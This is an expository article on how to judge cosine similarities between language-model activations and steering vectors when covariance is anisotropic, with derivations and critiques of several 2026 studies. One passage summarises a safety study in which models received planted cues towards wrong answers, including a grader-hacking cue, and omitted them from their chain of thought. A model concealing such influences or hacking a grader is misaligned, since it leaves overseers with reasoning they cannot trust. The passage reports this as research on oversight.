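# The null distribution of cosine similarity between AI model representations with anisotropic covariance

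## What a cosine similarity is judged against

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. For vectors x and y with d coordinates each, it is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + … + x_d y_d) / (|x| |y|)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same direction). People who study the internals of AI models use it constantly because almost everything they examine is a vector. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. The model's d numbers for one token at one layer make up an *activation*. An *embedding* is a similar vector that represents a whole passage, and search systems compare embeddings to match passages to queries.

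Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing from its internal activations, and they attach meanings to directions in activation space. They add a *steering vector* to activations to change the model's behaviour. This vector is usually the difference between the average activation on examples that show the behaviour and the average on examples that lack it. A *probe* is a linear classifier or regression fitted to activations, and its weight vector also serves as a direction. Cosine similarity can be used to compare directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses it to measure how well a steering vector matches each of the individual activation differences behind it. A high cosine between two directions may suggest that the features they represent are related, but it doesn't establish that they are.

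A toy model with d = 2 and activations (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2) shows why that can go wrong. The cosine of the first two is (2·1 + 1·2)/(√5·√5) = 0.8, which looks like strong agreement. The covariance matrix Σ records how the coordinates vary together. Because the mean is zero, each entry of Σ is an average product, which is 2.5 for each coordinate with itself and 2 for one with the other. The eigenvalues λ of Σ are the variances along its principal directions. They are 4.5 along (1, 1) and 0.5 along (1, −1), so nine tenths of the variance lies along one line. Any two different activations in this set have a cosine of 0.8, −0.8 or −1. Since 0.8 is the smallest absolute value possible, finding it between two activations is not evidence that they are especially related.

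### Null hypotheses and false positives

A cosine of 0.2 or 0.8 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the cosines that unrelated vectors would produce. A *null hypothesis* is a precise statement of what "unrelated" means, and the *null distribution* is the distribution of the cosine when that hypothesis is true. The *z-score* is the observed cosine minus the null mean, divided by the null standard deviation. A *false positive* is an unrelated pair that a researcher declares related. If the null distribution is roughly normal, a threshold of three standard deviations from the null mean produces false positives for about 0.27% of unrelated pairs, or one in 370. If the standard deviation used is too small, the z-scores are too large in magnitude and the false positive rate is higher.

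There is more than one reasonable null. *SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing steering experiments, compares a steering vector with three families of random direction. The first is isotropic, favouring no direction, and "preserves nothing but scale". The second is confined to the span of the eight principal directions along which activations vary most. The third randomly flips the signs of the paired differences used to build the steering vector, then averages them. The choice of null greatly affects how unusual a given cosine looks. Two independent random directions in an eight-dimensional subspace have cosines with a standard deviation of 1/√8 ≈ 0.35, however large d is, so a cosine of 0.2 is unremarkable. With isotropic directions and d = 4096, the same cosine is 12.8 standard deviations from zero.

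### The isotropic null

Most published thresholds are based on the isotropic null, in which directions are uniform on the sphere. The derivation below follows *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology* (Smith, Ortmann and colleagues, 2023), with the steps filled in.

Let u be a uniform random unit vector in d dimensions, and let v be any unit vector independent of u. We can rotate the space so that v becomes (1, 0, …, 0) without changing the dot product or the distribution of u. So cos(u, v) has the same distribution as u₁, the first coordinate of u. Only u needs to be uniform, so v can be fixed or drawn from any distribution on the unit sphere.

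(For a picture, Cook (2023), in *Random points in a high-dimensional orthant*, puts v at the north pole. The vectors perpendicular to it lie on the equator, and in high dimensions nearly all the area of a sphere is close to the equator.)

The mean and variance need only symmetry. Flipping the sign of u₁ leaves the distribution alone, so the mean is 0. The squares u₁² + … + u_d² add up to 1 and all have the same expectation, so each has expectation 1/d. Hence

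E[cos] = 0, Var(cos) = 1/d, and the standard deviation is 1/√d.

*Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) derives the variance by assuming only that the distribution stays the same when coordinates are swapped or change sign. This is weaker than assuming uniformity, since a random corner of a cube, with every coordinate equal to ±1/√d, also satisfies it. When the mean cosine is zero, Var(cos) = vᵀMv for a fixed v, where the *direction matrix* M is the average of uuᵀ and always has trace 1. The symmetries make M equal to the identity matrix divided by d.

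The full distribution does need uniformity. Take independent standard normal variables Z₁, …, Z_d and divide the vector by its length. The result is uniform on the sphere, so

u₁² = Z₁² / (Z₁² + W), where W = Z₂² + … + Z_d².

Z₁² and W are independent chi-squared variables with 1 and d − 1 degrees of freedom, and a ratio of this form follows a Beta(1/2, (d−1)/2) distribution. Frankl and Maehara (1990), in *Some Geometric Applications of the Beta Distribution*, prove the corresponding result for the angle between a line and a random subspace of any dimension. To get from the square back to the cosine c, put s = c². The change of variable brings in a factor 2|c|, and half of the probability goes to each sign, which leaves the density

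f(c) = (1 − c²)^((d−3)/2) / B(1/2, (d−1)/2),

where B is the beta function. (A reader who checks this against Smith and colleagues will find their intermediate density twice as large, because the halving is missing there. Their final result is correct.) Finally put b = (1 + c)/2. Then 1 − c² = 4b(1 − b), the density of b is proportional to b^((d−3)/2) (1 − b)^((d−3)/2), and therefore

(1 + cos)/2 ~ Beta((d−1)/2, (d−1)/2).

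As a check, a Beta(a, a) variable has variance 1/(4(2a + 1)), which is 1/(4d) when 2a = d − 1. Undoing the halving doubles the variable, so its variance is multiplied by 4, which gives 1/d again.

In three dimensions the density of the cosine is flat, and 80% of random pairs have a cosine above 0.2 or below −0.2. In d dimensions, the density of the angle θ between two random vectors is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, find that the rescaled angle is very close to normal from about five dimensions. They also make precise the folklore that random high-dimensional vectors are almost always nearly orthogonal. For any constant k above 1, the probability that the angle differs from 90° by more than √(k log d / d) radians goes to zero as d grows.

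The same algebra gives a t statistic. Since cos/√(1 − cos²) equals Z₁/√W,

t = √(d−1) · cos / √(1 − cos²)

follows Student's t distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom. This is nearly the textbook test for Pearson's correlation. Pearson's correlation is the cosine after each vector has had its own average subtracted, which uses up one dimension, so across d coordinates its null variance is 1/(d−1) and its t statistic has d − 2 degrees of freedom.

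| d | 1/√d | 3/√d | z for cosine 0.05 | z for cosine 0.2 | t for cosine 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 0.051 | 0.153 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 2560 | 0.020 | 0.059 | 2.5 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| 4096 | 0.016 | 0.047 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 13.1 |

At these sizes the normal approximation is very accurate. For d = 768, the exact chance of a cosine beyond ±3/√d is 0.265%, compared with 0.270% from the normal curve. The t statistic gives a probability of about two in a hundred million for a cosine of at least 0.2 in magnitude, so chance is not a plausible explanation for such a value if the isotropic null is the right one.

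### The yardstick in current use

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the fix-one-vector argument above to take 1/√384 ≈ 0.051 as the natural scale for its embeddings. Other work uses the yardstick to decide which results count.

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) study why some retrievers, the models that embed queries and passages for search, rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. They suspect the training data, in which the passages that annotators marked as relevant differ from the rest in surface features such as fluency, much as machine-written text differs from human text. To look for this overlap in the embeddings, they compare two kinds of difference vector. The first is the embedding of a machine-written passage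 minus that of its human counterpart, averaged within each dataset. The second is the average difference between relevant passages and non-relevant ones returned by a keyword search, both from the MS MARCO collection of search queries.

The embeddings have 768 coordinates, so the threshold is 3/√768 ≈ 0.108. It is used as a descriptive reference in the main text and as a "significance criterion" in an appendix. For most datasets, the cosine similarity between the machine-minus-human direction and the relevant-minus-non-relevant direction exceeds this threshold, though in a few cases it is near or below it. The machine-minus-human differences also point in similar directions, both within most datasets and between them.

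The within-dataset result is an average over many pairs, but 0.108 is the three-sigma threshold for a single pair. Under the isotropic null, the cosines of different pairs are uncorrelated, so an average over all 4,950 pairs among 100 vectors would have a standard deviation of about 0.0005. A threshold of 0.108 would therefore be extremely strict for testing the average against this null, and a dataset that fell below it could still be far outside chance.

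Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is idealised, because retriever embeddings can be anisotropic (spread unequally across directions). For one retriever, they also ran a check that randomly flips the signs of the observed differences, and all three kinds of alignment stayed significant. They also have evidence that doesn't depend on a threshold, since removing the machine-minus-human component from passage embeddings roughly halved the retrievers' average preference across 25 combinations of dataset and retriever.

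The other example comes from safety research. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and it is less useful for oversight if it leaves out what influenced the answer. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with a planted cue towards a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. They then built steering vectors to make the models acknowledge the cue, and compared vectors from different cues, datasets and construction methods. For calibration, they note that in these models, with d between 2,560 and 4,096, cosine similarities between random directions have a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020, "so |cos| > 0.05 already exceeds 3 SD". That is true only when d is at least 3,600, since at d = 2,560 a cosine of 0.05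 is about 2.5 SD.

On the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for three of the four cues had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82. The fourth vector, from a cue about hacking the grader, had cosines of −0.13 to −0.20 with the others. Nguyen and colleagues call it unaligned, but even by the largest of their standard deviations, those cosines are more than six standard deviations below zero. They also describe the vector from the BBH question set as aligned with none of the other dataset vectors, although two of its cosines were 0.15 and 0.17. Perhaps they use "aligned" to mean a large cosine rather than one distinguishable from zero. That would be sensible, but then the 0.05 line plays no part in deciding which vectors count as aligned.

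The cosines also did not track behaviour closely. The BBH vector still raised acknowledgement on MMLU, another question set. Vectors found by optimisation were almost perpendicular to those built from average differences (cosines within ±0.04) but steered about as well. On Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, even though steering had little effect on that model.

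In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (October 2026), Zeng, Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors for concepts such as happy versus sad, once from text and once from images, in models that generate both. They count a cosine as above the random baseline when it exceeds two standard deviations, about 0.03. For two of the models, 30 of 42 comparisons passed this threshold, with values up to 0.60. But they also report that in one of those models, two random activations of the same modality have a cosine of about 0.75, which is about 50 standard deviations by the same measure. They subtract the overall mean before comparing activations, and correctly note that this doesn't change steering vectors, because steering vectors are differences. However, taking a difference removes only a shared offset, not unequal variances.

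In these three studies, both vectors in each comparison come from a trained model. There is no reason to assume that either is uniform on the sphere, so the argument that needed just one uniform vector does not apply. This leaves open what should replace 1/√d when variance is unequal, and whether the conclusions change. Suppose the true null standard deviation for some 768-dimensional embedding were 0.1 rather than 0.036. Then about 28% of unrelated pairs would pass the 0.108 threshold, instead of roughly 0.3%. A cosine of 0.8 would still be eight standard deviations from zero, but one of 0.15 would not be unusual for an unrelated pair.

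## Three things called anisotropy

When 1/√d is too small, the usual explanation is anisotropy, but researchers use that word for at least three conditions. The mean activation may be far from zero, so that all activations tend to point the same way. The eigenvalues of the covariance may be unequal, so that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Or a few coordinates may take extreme values. Language models often show all three at once, but each can occur alone, and each affects a comparison between two steering vectors differently.

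A shifted mean can make cosine similarities high even when the covariance eigenvalues are equal. For example, the points (4, 4), (4, 2), (2, 4) and (2, 2) have mean (3, 3). Their coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the covariance is the identity matrix and both eigenvalues are 1. Yet every pair of points has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

The earlier toy activations, (2, 1), (1, 2) and their negatives, have unequal eigenvalues (4.5 and 0.5) but don't meet the other two conditions. Their mean is zero, and both coordinates have the same variance, so neither is extreme.

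For an extreme coordinate alone, suppose the first coordinate is 0 on 99% of tokens and either 10 or −10, equally often, on the rest. The second is 1 or −1, equally often and independently. The first coordinate then has variance 0.01 × 100 = 1, the same as the second, so the mean is zero and the covariance is again the identity. (Even so, about 98% of pairs have a cosine of exactly 1 or −1, because on most tokens only the second coordinate is nonzero. Equal eigenvalues don't guarantee uniform directions.)

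In real models, an extreme coordinate usually comes with one of the other conditions. If the rare values above were ±100, the variances would be 100 and 1, and the eigenvalues would be very unequal. If the coordinate were always near 100, it would shift the mean instead. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues found in *IsoScore* that the mean vector of GPT-2's embeddings had entries ranging from −32 to 198. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) reports that in almost every layer of the speech model wav2vec2, the coordinate with the highest mean exceeds the next by several orders of magnitude.

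### What each measure responds to

The most common measure is the average cosine of random pairs. It equals the squared length of the average unit vector, so it responds to a shifted mean and is zero whenever directions are symmetric about the origin, however unequal the eigenvalues are. The mean-norm ratio, which is the length of the mean activation divided by the average activation length, also measures a shifted mean. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses the two as complementary measures, but if all activations have the same length, the average cosine is the square of the mean-norm ratio.

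The *participation ratio* (PR) is computed from the eigenvalues of the covariance:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

The participation ratio (PR) equals d when all the eigenvalues are equal and 1 when all the variance lies along one line. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR = k. Moving the mean doesn't change PR, because the covariance is taken around the mean.

A single dominant direction is enough to make PR small. Suppose one direction has a share p of the variance and the other d − 1 directions divide the rest equally. Scale the eigenvalues so that they add up to 1. The large one is p and each of the others is (1 − p)/(d − 1), so the squares add up to p² + (d − 1) × ((1 − p)/(d − 1))², and

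PR = 1 / (p² + (1 − p)²/(d − 1)).

For d = 4096 and p = 0.32, the denominator is 0.1024 + 0.0001, which gives PR ≈ 9.8. The other 4,095 directions hold 68% of the variance but add only about 0.0001 to the denominator.

| Share p of one direction (d = 4096) | PR |
|---|---|
| 1/4096 (all equal) | 4096 |
| 1.4% | 2307 |
| 5% | 368 |
| 10% | 98 |
| 32% | 9.8 |
| 59% | 2.9 |

These are the largest possible values for each p, because dividing the remainder equally minimizes the sum of squares. The same upper bound holds if p is the variance share of a single coordinate. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries of the covariance matrix, which is at least the sum of the squared coordinate variances on its diagonal.

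The variance share of the top coordinate shows whether one coordinate dominates the variance. Unlike PR, it depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the data can spread one coordinate's variance over many without changing any cosine.

Rudman and colleagues proposed IsoScore to measure how evenly variance is distributed. It runs from 0, when all the variance lies along a line, to 1, when variance is equal in every direction. Its formula reduces to the participation ratio (PR), although the two look quite different. The derivation below uses S for the sum of the eigenvalues and Q for the square root of the sum of their squares, so PR = S²/Q².

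1. Multiply the eigenvalues by √d/Q, so that as a vector they have length √d.
2. The squared distance of this vector from (1, 1, …, 1) is d + d − 2√d · S/Q = 2d − 2√(d · PR).
3. The "isotropy defect" δ is that distance divided by √(2(d − √d)), so δ² = (d − √(d · PR)) / (d − √d).
4. The estimated number of dimensions in use is (d − δ²(d − √d))² / d. The inner bracket is √(d · PR), so the estimate is PR.
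5. IsoScore rescales this to run from 0 to 1, so IsoScore = (PR − 1)/(d − 1).

Rudman and colleagues give estimates of 2.00, 1.61 and 1.03 dimensions for samples from two-dimensional normal distributions with variance ratios of 1, 3 and 75. These closely match the participation ratios of 2, 1.6 and 1.03. The average cosine is about zero in all three cases. For a given d, IsoScore contains the same information as PR, but its scale is awkward for large models. For example, a PR of 9.8 in 4,096 dimensions is an IsoScore of 0.002.

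The measures disagree on the small examples as follows, with the average cosine taken over two independent draws.

| Example | Average cosine | PR (max 2) | Top coordinate's share | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted mean | 0.95 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| Unequal eigenvalues | 0 | 1.22 | 50% | 0.22 |
| Rare values of ±10 | 0 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| Rare values of ±100 | 0 | 1.02 | 99% | 0.02 |

None of the four measures detects the rare values of ±10. To find those, one has to look at the largest values directly.

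### Measurements on models

The idea that embeddings occupy a "narrow cone" dates from about 2019, when Kawin Ethayarajh reported average cosines approaching 1 in some layers of early language models. Studies up to 2021 mostly used the average cosine or another score that depends on the mean, and some reported that subtracting the mean restored isotropy. Rudman and colleagues objected that such scores would rate any centred data as isotropic. They measured IsoScores below 0.18 in every model they tried, including BERT and GPT-2. They also found lower average cosines than the earlier studies, and suggested that the difference came from sampling noise, since some of those studies had used as few as 1,000 pairs. Sampling noise can't explain a large gap, because a cosine has a standard deviation of at most 1, so the average over 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most 0.032.

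Average cosines remain high in newer models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports values from 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers where languages share the most structure. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models. The average cosine for wav2vec2 is 0.46. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) uses both average cosine and IsoScore, which is good practice because shifting the mean does not change IsoScore.

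In their study of cross-modal steering vectors, Zeng and colleagues report average cosines before and after centring at the middle layers of their three models. They scaled each activation to unit length, then subtracted the midpoint between the text and image averages.

| Pair of activations | UniAR, raw | UniAR, centred | Emu3.5, raw | Emu3.5, centred | Liquid, raw | Liquid, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
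| Both from text | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Both from images | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| One from each | 0.65 | −0.17 | 0.17 | −0.16 | 0.42 | −0.08 |

Centring on the midpoint between the text and image means accounts for nearly all of the 0.17 left over in UniAR. Let the average text direction be m + g and the average image direction be m − g, where m is the midpoint. The average cosine is |m + g|² within text, |m − g|² within images, and |m|² − |g|² between the two. The two within-modality values average to |m|² + |g|², which is 0.745 for UniAR, and the between value is 0.65, so |m|² ≈ 0.70 and |g|² ≈ 0.05. Subtracting m leaves the text activations with average g and the image activations with average −g, and their squared lengths average 1 − |m|² ≈ 0.30. The centred cosines should therefore be about ±|g|²/(1 − |m|²), which is ±0.16 before rounding the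 inputs. The same calculation gives ±0.16 for Emu3.5 and ±0.08 for Liquid. These cosines come from the gap between the text and image means, so they are not evidence about the eigenvalues.

For those, one needs the spectrum. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which examines how a language model represents demographic groups, reports both kinds of measurement. The mean-norm ratio of its 169 vectors is 0.95. Squaring it gives 0.90, which matches the median cosine reported for one of the middle layers. Centring removes the shifted mean but leaves the eigenvalues very unequal. The top three principal components still hold 31%, 20% and 12% of the variance, so PR must be between 5 and 7.

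Extreme coordinates vary greatly in size between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations as large as 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas the largest values in Llama-3-8B and a 7B OLMo model were only 30 to 40. In models with very large middle-layer activations, just one or two principal components explained 50–90% of the variance in those layers, while the other models needed hundreds.

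Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured the top coordinate's share directly and found 59% in Qwen2.5-7B, 32% in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.4% in OLMo-3-7B. By the ceiling above, PR can't exceed 2.9 in the Qwen model or 9.8 in the Llama model, and the ratios reported for comparable activations are even lower, close to 1. The 32% for Llama is surprising given the modest values in *Model Internal Sleuthing*. The two works used different versions of Llama, but the choice of tokens could matter as much, since massive activations appear only on some tokens and a sample might not include them.

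Reblitz-Richardson also found the opposite combination in OLMo-3. At the control token that ends the prompt, where the decision to refuse or comply can be read from the activations, the top coordinate has only 0.2% of the variance, but PR is 14.7. To see why, Reblitz-Richardson shuffled the values of each coordinate across texts, which preserves every coordinate's variance and destroys the correlations between coordinates. The real PR was only 6.6% of the shuffled one. So the eigenvalues are unequal because thousands of ordinary coordinates vary together, and removing an outlier would not help. (The sample had 240 texts. With n vectors the estimated PR can't exceed n − 1, so no small sample can show a PR in the thousands.)

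PR also changes with depth. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) trained 12-layer models with d = 768 and found a PR of about 10 in the middle of the network and 70 or more at the last layer. A PR measured at one layer or token position can't be used for another.

### What a difference of averages removes

Adding the same vector c to every activation doesn't change a steering vector computed as a difference of averages, because (a + c) − (b + c) = a − b. An average cosine of 0.75, or even 0.99, between UniAR's activations is therefore not evidence against the standard deviation of 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016 that Zeng and colleagues use for its steering vectors.

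Unequal covariance eigenvalues are an objection to using 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016 as the baseline standard deviation of the cosine in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Suppose that all the variance of the model's activations were divided equally among ten directions. If two random groups of texts don't differ systematically, subtracting one group's average activation from the other's cancels the mean and leaves a vector in that ten-dimensional subspace. If the averages are roughly normal, two independent differences point in random directions within the subspace, and their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, about 20 times the baseline.

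In UniAR's middle layers, the published cosines between text-derived and image-derived vectors are 0.31 for age, 0.20 for cleanness and 0.14 for chaos. If the null standard deviation is 1/√d, these are 20, 13 and 9 standard deviations from zero. If it is 0.32, all three would be within one standard deviation of zero, and even the two largest cosines, 0.47 for emotion and 0.60 for colour, would be within two.

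The true standard deviation is probably below 0.32, at least for Emu3.5, where the cosines for five of the eight concepts are within 0.02 of zero. If it were 0.32, the chance of so many near-zero values would be less than one in ten thousand. But this assumes that text vectors and image vectors vary in the same directions. If they mostly occupy different subspaces, their cosines would be small for that reason alone, and we could infer little about UniAR from the near-zero values.

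The April 2026 work on emotions in small models shows why it matters exactly what a researcher subtracts. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a strong axis of valence, from unpleasant to pleasant. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) looked for similar structure in much smaller models, using 20 emotions. No pair of opposites had a negative cosine. The lowest values reported were 0.182 for loving and hostile in Mistral 7B, and 0.322 for happy and sad in SmolLM2 1.7B. Jeong concluded that the mean-subtraction method does not produce vectors organised by valence in small models and raised the possibility of a capacity threshold, but cautioned that anisotropy might be partly responsible.

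The two groups subtracted different things, however. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average across all the emotions, and then removed the main directions of variation found in neutral text. In the better of Jeong's two methods, each vector is the average activation for one emotion minus the average for neutral text. (For the other method, which uses prewritten passages, Jeong mentions no subtraction.) Stories about any emotion may differ from neutral text in many shared ways. Call that shared difference s, and suppose happy and sad are exact opposites around it, so that the vectors are s + d and s − d. If s and d are perpendicular, the cosine is

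(|s|² − |d|²) / (|s|² + |d|²).

This is positive whenever s is longer than d, and it reaches 0.322 when s is 1.4 times as long. Two perfectly opposite emotions would then look mildly similar.

The shared baseline would make the cosines positive even if the vectors contained no information about emotion. Let e₁, e₂ and n be averages over equal numbers of unrelated texts, and let q be the expected squared distance of each average from the common mean. The vectors e₁ − n and e₂ − n both contain −n, so their expected dot product is q, while their expected squared lengths are 2q. Their cosine is therefore typically about 1/2, provided the variance is not concentrated in a few directions. With this method, the average cosine between Jeong's emotion vectors ranges from 0.357 to 0.633, depending on the model. These positive cosines are therefore not evidence against valence. The vectors are not just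 noise, though, since steering with them moved the output in the expected direction in 37 of 40 cases, as judged by a separate emotion classifier.

The comparison with an "anisotropy baseline" does not help either. Jeong compares the average of 0.357 for emotion vectors in SmolLM2 with an average cosine of 0.808 between raw activations on neutral sentences, and interprets the gap as confirmation of emotion-specific structure. But the raw activations include the shifted mean, which subtracting the neutral average has already removed from the emotion vectors, so vectors built from arbitrary groups of text could show a similar gap.

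In other small models, opposite emotions do have opposed vectors when researchers subtract the average across emotions. Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026), in *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, used this method in a 4B cybersecurity model and found a cosine of −0.83 between optimistic and upset, against 0.97 between happy and joyful. In Llama 3.1 8B, which Jeong also tested, Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, found negative dot products for all five opposite pairs examined, including happy and sad. Hong computed these after projecting the vectors onto the model's output vocabulary, so they are not directly comparable with cosines between activations. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, found a valence axis in all six Gemma 2 models tested, from 2B to 27B, and its correlation with human ratings was between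 0.71 and 0.78.

These results make a capacity threshold at this scale unlikely. They don't prove that the neutral baseline caused Jeong's positive cosines, because the later studies also used far more text (360 to 1,200 stories per emotion, compared with 10) and read activations from deeper layers. Subtracting the average of Jeong's 20 vectors before scaling them to unit length would be an easy way to test this.

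Subtracting the average across emotions pushes cosines downwards, since vectors that add up to zero can't all point the same way. With two emotions it would force a cosine of −1, but with 171 vectors of equal length it only forces the average cosine between different emotions to be −1/170, or about −0.006, so the subtraction can't explain a cosine of −0.83.

Subtracting the mean also leaves the eigenvalues unequal. In the cybersecurity model, two principal components hold 38.6% and 18.2% of the variance among the 171 emotion vectors, so the participation ratio is at most about 5.5 in a space of 2,560 dimensions. The isotropic null for that space has a standard deviation of 0.02, but cosines between randomly chosen pairs of the centered vectors would be spread far more widely.

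## The variance of the cosine when variances are unequal

The participation ratio (PR) converts directly into a standard deviation. Smith and colleagues work on biological signatures, such as the changes in gene expression that different drugs cause, and wanted to know how the covariance of the data affects the cosines between unrelated signatures. For two independent vectors with mean zero and the same covariance, they find that

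Var(cos) ≈ Σλ² / (Σλ)² = 1/PR.

So PR replaces the d of the isotropic null. For the emotion vectors of the cybersecurity model, PR is at most about 5.5, so the formula gives a standard deviation of at least 0.43, compared with 0.02 under the isotropic null. But the formula is an approximation, and it is least accurate when PR is this small.

### Replacing lengths by their expected size

The moments of the cosine are hard to calculate because it is a ratio of random quantities, so Smith and colleagues treat the lengths in the denominator as constants. Rotating both vectors together doesn't change their cosine, so we can choose axes along the principal directions, where the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances λ₁, …, λ_d.

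1. The dot product x·y = Σxᵢyᵢ has mean zero. Its terms are uncorrelated with each other, and each has variance E[xᵢ²]E[yᵢ²] = λᵢ². The variance of the dot product is therefore Σλ².
2. The expected squared length of each vector is Σλ. Replace |x||y| by this number.
3. Divide the variance of the dot product by (Σλ)², which gives 1/PR.

Step 1 is exact and doesn't require normally distributed data. All the error comes from step 2. The result is called the *plug-in variance* because it uses the covariance of the vectors before they are scaled to unit length.

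If every vector has the same length, step 2 is exact too. The toy activations with eigenvalues 4.5 and 0.5 all have length √5, and their plug-in variance is (4.5² + 0.5²)/5² = 0.82. The squared cosine between two independent draws is 1 half the time and 0.64 the other half, so its average is also 0.82.

For Gaussian data, the squared length is a sum of terms λᵢZᵢ², where the Zᵢ are independent standard normal variables. Its variance is 2Σλᵢ², so its standard deviation divided by its mean is √(2/PR). (The main text of Smith and colleagues has σ² in the numerator of this ratio where σ⁴ belongs, but their derivation is correct.) The relative standard deviation is 3% if PR is 2,307, 24% if PR is 34, and 83% if PR is 2.9. Treating the squared length as a constant is hard to justify in the last case.

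The approximation therefore requires that no single eigenvalue dominates. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2024), in *Axis Tour*, prove the matching result for coordinates with equal variances, which is that √d · cos approaches a standard normal distribution as d grows, provided that no one product xᵢyᵢ dominates the dot product (Lindeberg's condition). With unequal variances, the largest share of the variance in any one direction has to shrink towards zero as d grows. A direction that keeps 10% of the variance violates this condition, however many other directions there are.

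Smith and colleagues also prove that the error in the plug-in variance is at most C/d for some constant C, as long as the eigenvalues stay within fixed bounds. This bound is weak because the variance itself is of order 1/d under those conditions, so the theorem does not rule out an error as large as the variance.

Their simulations are more reassuring, at least for fairly flat spectra. For each dimension from 100 to 1,000, in steps of 100, they generated ten sets of eigenvalues from gamma distributions with random shape and rate parameters. They then sampled 2,000 normal vectors per set and compared the variance of the cosines with the formula. The correlation between the predicted and simulated variances was 0.9995, and the largest deviations were at d = 100.

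However, a constant factor doesn't affect a correlation, so the correlation would still be 1 if the formula were always 20% too high. The spectra were also much flatter than those of many language models. When the eigenvalues follow a gamma distribution with shape k, PR is roughly d · k/(k + 1). Smith and colleagues drew k from an exponential distribution with mean 0.5, so PR was more than a quarter of d in about half of the spectra and less than 1% of d in only about 2% of them. In the Llama model whose top coordinate holds 32% of the variance, PR is at most 0.24% of d.

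### When the mean is not zero

The same substitution gives results for vectors with a mean μ. The expected squared length becomes |μ|² + Σλ, and Smith and colleagues obtain

E[cos] ≈ |μ|² / (|μ|² + Σλ)

Var(cos) ≈ Σλᵢ(λᵢ + 2μᵢ²) / (|μ|² + Σλ)².

The formula for the mean cosine explains why raw activations have high average cosines. If the squared length of the mean activation is three times the total variance, unrelated activations have an average cosine of about 0.75, as in UniAR.

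The variance formula is much less reliable than the mean formula. For the earlier four points with mean (3, 3) and identity covariance, the formulas give a mean of 18/20 = 0.9 and a variance of 38/400, which is a standard deviation of 0.31. The actual mean is 0.95 and the actual standard deviation is 0.06.

The error from holding the length constant persists as d grows, so it isn't just a result of testing a high-dimensional approximation unfairly in two dimensions. When a vector extends further along the mean direction, both its length and its dot product with other vectors increase. These effects largely cancel in the cosine, but holding the length constant leaves only the increase in the dot product.

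To keep both, write x = μ + a and y = μ + b, and let T = Σλ, L = |μ|² + T and m = |μ|²/L, the approximate mean cosine. The squared length of x is L + 2μ·a + (|a|² − T), so to first order

1/|x| ≈ (1/√L) · [1 − μ·a/L − (|a|² − T)/(2L)],

and likewise for y. Multiplying these by the dot product |μ|² + μ·a + μ·b + a·b and keeping the leading terms gives

cos ≈ m + [(1 − m)(μ·a + μ·b) + a·b − (m/2)(|a|² + |b|² − 2T)] / L.

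For Gaussian data the terms in the square brackets are uncorrelated. The terms in μ contribute 2(1 − m)²Σλᵢμᵢ² to the variance, a·b contributes Σλ², and the terms in the squared lengths contribute m²Σλ². Hence

Var(cos) ≈ [(1 + m²)Σλ² + 2(1 − m)²Σλᵢμᵢ²] / L².

When m = 0, this formula reduces to the plug-in variance. With m = 0.75 and equal eigenvalues, it gives a standard deviation of 0.35/√d, whereas the formula that assumes constant lengths gives 0.66/√d. At m = 0.9, the standard deviation from the constant-length formula is about three times too high.

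When Smith and colleagues simulated non-zero means, the correlation with theory was lower, at 0.9886, and the deviations occurred at small variances. They suggest that sampling error partly explains the deviations. The approximation probably also contributes, because a large mean both reduces the variance and makes the formula overestimate it.

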